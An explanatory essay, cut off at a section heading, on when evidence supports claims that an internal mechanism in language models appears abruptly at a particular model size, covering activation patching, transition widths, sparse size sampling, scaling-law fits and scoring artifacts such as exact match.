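# Evidence for abrupt emergence: when can we say that a mechanism appears suddenly at a particular model size?

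## What it means to say that a mechanism appears abruptly at a model size

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers usually release these models in several sizes under one name, as a model family. Researchers who study the models' internals sometimes report that the larger models in a family contain a mechanism that the smaller ones lack. If such a mechanism appears suddenly at some size, researchers may learn very little about large models by testing small ones.

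*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests whether a model's internal state at the line break of a rhyming couplet already determines how the second line will end. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, Ma and Rui replaced that state with one taken from a poem with a different rhyme, and the second line switched to the other rhyme in 67% of trials. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the same replacement never changed the rhyme. The paper calls this kind of planning an emergent phenomenon "tied to specific model scale and architecture", but it is unclear what these two results allow us to conclude about size.

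### Size, training and the inside of a model

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network. Training sets them: the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and an optimizer nudges the parameters so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means better prediction. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, and a common rule of thumb estimates it:

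compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

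The literature uses "scale" for all of these quantities, but they don't always increase together. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used similar compute. Wei and colleagues found that on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. The models that clearly beat guessing had between 70 and 280 billion parameters, a fourfold range, but used between 3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ operations, less than a twofold range. Anyone who claims a threshold therefore has to say which quantity it applies to.

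The network is a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, which in Gemma-3-27B is a list of 5,376 numbers, and each of that model's 62 layers adds something to it. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, and feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position separately. The values the network computes for a particular input are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training.

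A capability is what a model can do, judged from its outputs. A mechanism is an internal computation that causes a behaviour, and researchers identify it by intervening on the model's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define mechanisms similarly in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They say a mechanism is usually described as a circuit, which is the subset of components and connections that jointly carry out the computation.

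### How researchers look for a mechanism

Most of the evidence comes from four tools, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the coming rhyme word, from a model's activations. Accurate prediction is evidence that the information is present at that point in the network, but later layers may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. One way to check for this is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the first one does.

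Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, stores an activation from the second run, and then repeats the first run with the stored activation in place of the original. If M is a score computed from the output, the effect is

s = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

and a large effect shows that the activation at that place influences the output. Ma and Rui's percentages come from this method, with the share of redirected rhymes as the score. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information along a second route that the patch left alone.

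Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations. Researchers often compute the vector as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts that call for one rhyme and prompts that call for another. If the output shifts as intended, the vector has causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may also work through pathways that have little to do with how the model ordinarily produces the behaviour.

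A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block using many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are easier to label than raw activations, and researchers can trace how one feature drives another. But the copy is approximate, so it can miss a mechanism that exists in the original model. When researchers replaced every feed-forward block of an 18-layer model with a transcoder that spans layers, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

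Whether a circuit counts as "present" or "absent" can also depend on the method used to find it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two methods of scoring which components matter for a task. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either. The overlap was higher, at 56%, between circuits that one of the methods produced for two different tasks. A finding that a large model has a circuit and a small one lacks it therefore means little unless the researchers used the same method, with the same settings, on both.

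### The 2022 definition, and why a mechanism needs other evidence

Most of the literature uses the definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that performance stays near random up to a critical threshold and then climbs well above it, and that nobody could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from smaller models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in an explainer that the formal definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly mean both. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at age five but acquired them gradually.

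It helps to keep the two ideas apart. Emergence, as the word is used here, is absence in smaller models and presence in larger ones, with nothing implied about speed. A change is abrupt if it happens over a range of scale much narrower than the trend in smaller models would suggest. One can put a number on this with the transition width, the factor in model size over which a measure rises from 10% to 90% of its final value. Suppose the measure follows an S-shaped curve in the number of parameters N,

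m(N) = 1 / (1 + (N₅₀/N)ᵏ)

where N₅₀ is the size at which it reaches half its final value and k sets the steepness. The width is then 81^(1/k). With k = 1 the rise takes an 81-fold increase in size, with k = 2 a ninefold one, and with k = 4 a threefold one. All three curves satisfy the 2022 definition if one compares a small enough model with a large enough one.

Deciding when an ability is present also requires choosing how much accuracy is enough. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Based on those figures, one could just as well say that the ability emerges at 175 billion.

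The 2022 definition concerns capabilities, and Wei and colleagues measured only outputs. That isn't enough to support a claim about a mechanism, because a model's behaviour and internals can change separately. A prompt that asks a model to work step by step can raise its score on mathematical problems without changing its parameters. All-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual improvement look like a leap, though how often it does so is disputed. Models can also produce the same behaviour in different ways, which readers can't distinguish from the text alone. Ma and Rui found that most of the models they tested draw the rhyme in a couplet directly from the last word of the first line throughout, without passing it through the line break.

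The reverse case, in which a mechanism forms before behaviour shows it, is best documented in small networks that learn addition modulo a fixed number. Such a network first memorises its training examples and stays near chance on new ones for a long time, then quite suddenly gets the new ones right. This pattern is known as grokking. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers worked out the algorithm inside the finished network and then measured how much of it existed at earlier points in training. The algorithm had been growing gradually the whole time that accuracy on new examples stayed near chance. Accuracy jumped once the general solution was complete and the memorised one disappeared.

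Krakauer and colleagues, who approach the subject from complexity science, argue that calling something emergence requires internal evidence. In a fluid, large-scale order arises from simple parts following simple rules. They call language models "knowledge-in" systems, by contrast, because training writes the structure of a large body of text into every component, so an impressive output may reflect only what training put there. They therefore hold that behaviour alone cannot establish that a network has reorganised itself. Establishing this requires a compact internal description that predicts the behaviour without tracking every weight.

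They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new organisation that arises as the number of components increases, a rapid or discontinuous change, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and generalization across tasks. Only the second involves speed, and they state that emergence does not require a discontinuity. A discontinuity is not sufficient either. A program that works only when its last loop is in place will jump in performance when that loop is added, but they would not call the jump emergent.

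Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They ask whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit predicts the behaviour without reference to the weights. According to them, researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue this way. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees about what needs to be shown, arguing that neural networks are complex nonlinear systems whose abilities are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics or biology, and that the dispute over metrics overlooks this. But if every ability of a network is emergent, calling one of them emergent doesn't tell us at what parameter count it appears, or how abruptly.

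The strict standard is probably more than a question about model size requires. A patching experiment can show that an activation at one position drives the rhyme, and this is already the right kind of evidence, even without a compact theory of the network. Krakauer and colleagues' rule against inferring internal change from a benchmark curve still applies.

### Four claims that often travel together

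A sentence such as "planning emerges at 27 billion parameters" can carry any of these claims:

1. The mechanism differs between two particular models.
2. The mechanism grows with size across a range of models.
3. Size causes the mechanism to appear.
4. The change is abrupt and happens at a stated size.

Ma and Rui's patching result supports the first claim well. The 95% confidence intervals are 57–75% for the 27-billion-parameter model and 0–4% for the 12-billion-parameter one. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with twenty samples each, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

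Showing that a mechanism grows with model size requires testing more than one model, and the growth could be gradual or abrupt. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make this kind of claim about a different model family, Qwen 3, where steering on rhyme features changes the rhyme in the larger models they tested. Their title refers to growth, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence of an abrupt appearance.

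The causal claim is that the mechanism would appear in the smaller model if only its size were increased. Comparing two models from the same family may not test this, since their developer may have trained them on different amounts of data or by different methods. Ma and Rui's results also show that size alone isn't sufficient. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are both larger than Gemma-3-27B, but patching the line break had almost no effect in either. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training sets the Gemma model apart.

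Researchers can also wrongly attribute a model's failure to something other than its size. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning in context, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters, doing much better than its 62-billion-parameter version. They also caution that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, and that better data may lower it.

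The fourth claim is the most demanding because it needs a measure, an axis, a stated location on that axis, and an expected trend to compare the change with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends treating emergence as "a limit problem for observables", which means fixing the quantity to measure and asking how it behaves as models grow. On that reading, "planning" has no threshold until someone specifies how to measure it. Whether a change is abrupt is also independent of whether size caused it. Increasing size could produce a mechanism gradually, and a sharp difference between two models of neighbouring sizes could come from a change in their data.

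### Jumps across sizes and jumps during training

"Abrupt" can also describe a mechanism that forms suddenly within one training run, between one saved checkpoint and the next. This is easy to confuse with abruptness across model sizes, but it is a change over training tokens at a fixed size and by itself implies nothing about how finished models of different sizes compare.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed several kinds of attention head through training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each released with 154 checkpoints. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it last time, formed in most models soon after about 2 billion tokens. Heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens.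 The timing was similar and the algorithm stayed much the same, even though the largest model is forty times the size of the smallest. These mechanisms appear early in each run, with no size threshold anywhere in the range.

Sudden learning can, however, produce a size threshold when every model gets the same training budget. Suppose a mechanism forms after T(N) tokens in a model with N parameters, and training stops at D tokens. The finished model has the mechanism only if T(N) is less than D. Even if T(N) falls slowly and smoothly as N grows, it still drops below D at some size, and only finished models above that size have the mechanism. A longer training run would move the threshold to a smaller model, so the jump, though real, depends on the training budget as well as model size.

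Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. On a task of continuing a repeated string, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. Patching the attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it reproduced most of the improvement, so the earlier model had been missing those patterns. Larger models made the jump earlier on average. All ten runs at each of 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, while some of the smaller models had not learned it by the end of training.

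The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models learn sooner, but they used different tasks and model sizes. Tigges and colleagues found that learning speeds up with size only to a point, after which extra parameters make no difference or slow it down. Baherwani and colleagues looked mostly at smaller models, where extra parameters may still have sped up learning.

Abrupt emergence matters for forecasting because developers and regulators want to know what a large model will contain before anyone trains it. They can largely predict its loss, which falls along a smooth curve that researchers have followed over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a few small training runs give a usable estimate for a large one. A mechanism that grows smoothly might be predictable in the same way, but one that truly jumps would not be, since measurements below the jump contain no trend to extend.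 CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would leave little time to prepare. The location of a mechanism also matters, because developers who tune a monitoring technique on a small model may end up monitoring the wrong place in a large one. In the smaller Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, patching at the line break redirected the rhyme in 1%, 0% and 0% of trials. A forecaster with only those three figures would have predicted roughly zero for the 27-billion-parameter model.

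## How testing few model sizes can create or hide a jump

Training a large model is expensive, so developers rarely release more than a handful of sizes. The Gemma 3 models in the rhyme experiment have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, each two to four times as many as the one before. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes in older families: four for GPT-2, five each for T5 and BLOOM, six for GPT-Neo and nine for OPT. The average step from one size to the next ranges from 2.3-fold (GPT-2) to 4.2-fold (BLOOM). Researchers who study models' internals often test even fewer sizes. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) covers 24 checkpoints from eight families, with at most four from each.

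If a mechanism is absent at one model size and present at the next, it appeared somewhere in between, but the two measurements don't show where or how quickly. Wei and colleagues list an "emergent scale" for each ability in their catalogue, which is always the size of a model that somebody tested. For truthful question answering in DeepMind's Gopher family, they give 280 billion parameters. The next smaller model has 7.1 billion. The ability may have appeared at 8 billion or at 250 billion, or it may have grown slowly across the 40-fold range.

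### A gradual change that looks like a jump

Let y be the share of trials in which a mechanism shows up, and suppose that it follows the S-shaped curve from the previous section, with midpoint N₀ and steepness k. In terms of the logarithm of the number of parameters N, this is a logistic curve:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(ln N − ln N₀)))

The log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), then equal k(ln N − ln N₀). They rise in a straight line with ln N, so there is no size at which the mechanism switches on. Between y = 10% and y = 90%, the log-odds rise from −2.197 to 2.197, so the two sizes differ by 4.39/k in ln N. The transition width is therefore exp(4.39/k), the same as the earlier 81^(1/k).

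In an invented model family with k = 3 and a midpoint of 17 billion parameters, the share of trials showing the mechanism rises from 10% to 90% between about 8 and 35 billion parameters, a transition width of 4.3. If the developer releases models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters, the mechanism appears in about 0%, 1%, 17% and 85% of trials. Most people would read this as a jump at 30 billion. Two more models, at 14 and 20 billion, would show the mechanism in about 36% and 62% of trials, making the gradual rise clear.

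The trend across the small models also looks flatter than it is. Their success rates on the curve are 0.02% and 0.5%, a 27-fold increase, but an experiment with 100 trials per model would usually not detect it, because the 3-billion-parameter model would have no successes 58% of the time.

We can try the same arithmetic on GPT-3's three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The first two points imply a k of about 2.8 and a transition width of about 5. The last two imply a k of about 1.5 and a width of about 20. So accuracy rose more slowly after 13 billion parameters than the earlier trend suggested, which is weak evidence against an abrupt jump. It is weak because the first estimate depends heavily on the 1% score, which a few extra correct answers would change a lot, and because a sudden rise could have occurred in the 13-fold gap between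 the two largest models.

### Jumps and reversals that fall between the tested sizes

Testing only a few model sizes can also hide a real jump. Suppose that a mechanism never appears in models below 50 billion parameters and always appears from that size up, but researchers test only models with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. A line between their two points rises steadily, so the change looks gradual.

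Testing too few sizes can also hide a rise followed by a fall. If a mechanism operates in 1% of trials at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 5.5 billion and 1% again at 10 billion, testing only the smallest and largest models would show almost no sign of it. Such a rise and fall could happen if larger models do the task in a different way.

Some measurements reverse direction as models grow. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* classes Gemma 2 as a "non-monotonic scaling case", meaning that its largest activations don't consistently grow or shrink from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. Testing only the smallest and largest models would have hidden this. The paper covers only two sizes of Gemma 3, too few to show a reversal. Another example is double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls with size, rises for a while and then falls again.

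### What the axes do to the eye

Researchers usually plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance. On this axis, the invented family's line is 4.5 times as steep between 10 and 30 billion parameters as between 3 and 10 billion, so the graph bends sharply at 10 billion. On a linear axis, the same measurements give a line that is only 1.4 times as steep in the second stretch as in the first, and growth looks fairly steady from 3 billion onwards. Even a score that rises by the same amount for every added billion parameters curves upwards on a logarithmic axis.

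A linear axis also misleads when the range of model sizes is wide. On an axis from 0 to 175 billion parameters, models below 13 billion occupy only the first 7% of the width, so a rise that spans several doublings in size there looks abrupt.

Joining the points with straight lines also misleads, because the bend always falls on a tested model and makes that model's size look like a threshold. Plotting the points without lines would avoid this, and plotting log-odds on the vertical axis would turn a logistic rise into a straight line.

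### Telling a step from a smooth curve

A step is what the logistic curve becomes as k grows without limit. The statistical question is therefore how large a k the data allow. One fits both a steep and a gradual curve, works out how probable each makes the data, and penalises the one with more adjustable parameters. A common yardstick is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

where p is the number of fitted parameters, L is the probability of the data under the best fit, and lower is better.

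With only four sizes, this rarely gives a clear answer, mainly because nobody knows in advance where the curve will level off. The four readings in the invented family came from a gradual curve that levels off at 100%, but a much steeper curve that levels off at 85% fits them about equally well. The steeper curve has k = 20, a midpoint of 10.7 billion parameters and a transition width of only 1.25.

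| Parameters | Gradual curve (k = 3) | Steep curve (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 1% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 17% | 17% |
| 14 billion (not released) | 36% | 85% |
| 20 billion (not released) | 62% | 85% |
| 30 billion | 85% | 85% |

One extra model at 14 billion parameters would easily separate the two curves. Without it, they differ only at 3 billion, where the gradual curve predicts a success rate of 0.5% and the steep one practically zero. If the gradual curve is correct, it would take about 550 trials on the 3-billion-parameter model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and a success would distinguish the curves only if the test never produces false positives.

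Running more trials on the same models is of limited use. It measures those models more precisely, but a second training run at the same size might have produced a different result. For a claim about model size, 400 trials spread across four models are therefore closer to a sample of four than of 400. A curve with an adjustable floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness has four parameters, so fitting it to four points leaves no data to test the fit. The usual small-sample correction to the AIC, a score for comparing fitted curves, divides by n − p − 1, where n is the number of points and p the number of parameters. With four points, this is zero even for a three-parameter curve, so the correction is undefined.

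### Curves that bend sharply without breaking

The logistic curve is only one possible shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more general one, made of power laws that join smoothly. With one bend, or "break", it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the measure, x is whatever is being scaled, a is the limit that y approaches, d is the location of the break and f sets how sharp it is. On logarithmic axes, and with a subtracted, the slope changes from −c₀ well below d to −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. Differentiating shows that the slope makes this change along a logistic curve with k = 1/f, so its transition width is exp(4.39f). With f = 0.25, the change takes a threefold increase in x. With f near zero, the curve has a corner that is hard to tell from a true discontinuity.

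Caballero and colleagues trained a one-layer network on four-digit addition, varying the number of training examples rather than the size of the model. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each point. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the rest of the curve accurately only when their data included points at 720 or more. In a noise-free simulation, they still needed points at 415 or more. So even when a curve is smooth, the points before a break can be almost useless for predicting it.

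The formula in "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 75% of the language tasks compared. But the paper acknowledges that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone doesn't show that a break is real. The paper suggests choosing the number of breaks by holding back the largest few points and checking which version predicts them best. Even one break requires six constants, more than a family of four models can determine. "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" reports some accurate extrapolations from seven sizes of GPT-3, but says that for many other tasks, results vary so much between training runs that seven sizes are far too few.

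Later work uses the term "broken" more loosely. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute with the sum of two declining power laws. With positive coefficients, that sum can only bend towards slower improvement, so it cannot fit a sudden acceleration. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many scaling curves stay flat near their initial performance before gradually becoming a power law, a shape that the simplest formulas cannot produce. Near-zero scores in several small models are therefore weak evidence of a threshold.

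### Open suites with more sizes

Some researchers have trained model families specifically to compare sizes. Biderman and colleagues gave every Pythia model the same data in the same order, and *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of the five smallest sizes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) released about 1,900 very small models. Microsoft trained a ladder of five models smaller than its MAI-Base-2, and *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ladder's loss curves.

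| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Runs and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 sizes, 14 million to 12 billion | 300 billion at every size | 154 checkpoints per run |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million | 300 billion at every size | 10 runs per size, 154 checkpoints each |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion | 100 per parameter | 3 runs per size and dataset, the extra ones cut short below 1 billion |
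| Kricheli and colleagues | 5 to 77 million | Varying ratios to parameters | About 1,900 models, with checkpoints |
| MAI-Base-2 ladder | 5 sizes with roughly 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters, then one with 80 billion | 625 per active parameter | Loss curves; patching would also need the weights |

None of these includes many model sizes between 12 and 30 billion parameters, which would be needed to check the Gemma result. They are more useful for studying mechanisms that small models can already form.

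Even a well-controlled suite of models changes more than one thing from size to size. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers, the one with 1 billion has 16, and the one with 1.4 billion has 24. A mechanism that needs 20 layers in sequence could therefore appear, vanish and come back as models grow. In DataDecide, the 16-million-parameter model has 8 layers, while the 20-million-parameter model has 16 layers and hidden vectors with slightly fewer dimensions, so a jump between those two might come from depth rather than parameter count.

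The gap between two model sizes also depends on which parameters one counts. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters, which translate between tokens and vectors. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model is 2.3 times as large as its 70-million-parameter model by total count, but 4.5 times as large without the embeddings. A transition width calculated from total parameters will therefore differ from one calculated without embeddings.

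The suites also treat training data differently. Pythia holds the number of tokens fixed, so tokens per parameter fall from over 4,000 at 70 million parameters to 25 at 12 billion. DataDecide holds the ratio fixed, so parameters and tokens grow together. Kricheli and colleagues show what this costs when one fits the usual formula for loss,

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. If D is always r times N, and α and β are nearly equal (as they often are), the first two terms merge into (A + B/r^α)/N^α. The data then determine the sum in brackets but hardly constrain A and B separately. In their experiments, designs that broke this fixed link predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of comparisons. They studied loss, but the problem carries over to mechanisms. If every model gets 100 tokens per parameter, a threshold at 10 billion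 parameters is equally a threshold at 1 trillion tokens.

### When checkpoints can stand in for missing sizes

A single training run can supply dozens of checkpoints, and using them to fill the gaps between model sizes often helps when the measure is loss. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) reports that Choshen and colleagues found that including intermediate checkpoints makes fitted scaling laws substantially more accurate. Magnusson and colleagues nevertheless left them out when they fitted loss to compute. Developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of training, so a run stopped halfway is not equivalent to a shorter run that finished.

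Bu and colleagues set out when checkpoints from different sizes can share one curve. Let x be the fraction of training completed, after an initial settling-in period, and let L₀ be a fitted constant. They find that

(L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀) ≈ Φ(x)

with the same function Φ for every size. This requires a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the same optimizer and the same shape of learning-rate schedule, with the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) adjusted to the length of the run. They also recommend models of at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100. From models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. The method also worked for some benchmark scores, but they did not test it on mechanisms, and Pythia fails the first condition.

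A checkpoint can reasonably substitute for a missing model size only if the mechanism depends on how far training has progressed. Induction heads seem to be such a case, since they form after a similar number of tokens in most Pythia models. If the mechanism needs a certain number of layers or a certain width, checkpoints don't help, because a half-trained model with 30 billion parameters has the same architecture as the finished one. Researchers can check this by comparing checkpoints from two of the sizes they have, matched for loss. If the mechanism appears equally often at both sizes, it is reasonable to plot it against loss and use more checkpoints to fill in the gaps.

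In the Pythia models, van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy dropped between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 training steps at every size they trained except 410 million parameters, so a small model can score worse at a late checkpoint than at an earlier one. Biderman and colleagues found that after 65,000 of the 143,000 steps, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data. This pattern was largely absent from the smaller models, so testing only those models, even at many checkpoints, would have revealed little of it.

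## How the choice of score can create or hide a jump

A score that gives no credit for partial progress can make steady improvement look like a jump, even when researchers test more model sizes. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this explains why many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent seemed to appear suddenly. The paper studies abilities, but the same problem affects the scores researchers use for mechanisms.

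### How exact match makes a smooth improvement look sudden

Suppose the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that loss = (c/N)ᵃ for some positive constants c and a. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the right token is

p = exp(−(c/N)ᵃ)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the researcher uses exact match, which gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If errors at different positions are independent, the average score is about pᴸ. Token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer, is about L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer, and a loss that halves whenever the model doubles in size (a = 1), the two scores look like this:

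| Relative model size | p | Exact match | Wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 6.6 | 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 13.5 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The smallest model can't do the task at all when scored by exact match, and most of the improvement comes late, but the number of wrong tokens falls most at the first increase in size. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. If a model that gets one digit right is more likely to get the next one right, exact match will be higher than pᴸ and closer to p.

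The formula also limits how much of a jump exact match can explain. Since pᴸ = exp(−L × loss), a rise from 10% to 90% requires the loss on each token to fall about 22-fold, whatever the length of the answer. A longer answer moves the rise to larger models but, under the power law, doesn't change the transition width. If exact match rises that much over a twofold range of sizes, the loss on those tokens must itself have dropped abruptly, so the choice of score doesn't explain the jump.

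### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When answers had four or five digits, exact match jumped as model size increased, while token edit distance improved smoothly on the same outputs. Exact match also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as pᴸ predicts. But the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and neither score would reveal a sudden change at a size between them.

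BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, many of which have several scores. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 39 of these scores and found that at most five ever produced a curve that looked emergent. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of cases used either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs are public. On tasks where multiple-choice grade showed a jump, they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

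They also warn about the number of comparisons. With 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations, and a few will probably show a jump by chance.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when success required several correct answers in a row. A cut-off can create an apparent jump in any continuous quantity, including the size of an activation, and the usual definition of activation outliers contains several cut-offs.

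A jump in exact match is real, and it matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. But it is not enough to infer that something inside the model changed abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues say, however, that their results do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Successes too rare to register

A separate problem is that small test sets may miss rare successes. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, all four GPT-3 models did better than chance, even when scored by exact match.

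Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object to replacing the score, since a smooth substitute can't explain a sudden rise in the score that people care about. They keep the pass-or-fail test and measure it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them pass, and estimates the success rate as

PU = r / K

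where K is the number of samples it took. They set r to 1 or 2 and typically gave up after 100,000 samples. With r = 1, the estimate is too high on average: if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average of 1/K is about 7 in 1,000. Waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000 that ordinary tests would record as zero, and these rates rose steadily with size. By the same reasoning as above, they expected

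PU ≈ exp(−cN⁻ᵃ)

so that log(−log PU) falls in a straight line with log N. From models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would pass 5.987% of the time on a set of programming problems, and it passed 5.990% of the time. That was their best result. Three other predictions missed by between 1.7% and 19%, and 2.4 billion parameters is only 1.6 times 1.5 billion.

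Finer measurement didn't make every curve follow this law. On five of eight tasks that require picking up unusual patterns from examples, success grew faster than the straight line predicts. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues prove that having multiple steps can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the law, because the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole task. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the task and that a faster-improving one becomes dominant as models grow. A curve based on two circuits fitted better, but it also has more adjustable constants, and they didn't look for the circuits inside the models.

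PassUntil works only where guessing almost never succeeds, so it can't be used for multiple-choice questions. It would suit the rhyme experiment better. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rhyme never switched in 100 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. If it never switched in 10,000 trials, that limit would fall to about 0.04%, though only for the same five pairs of prompts. At rates that low, researchers would also have to check how often the rhyme changes without any patch.

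### A turn that survives continuous scores

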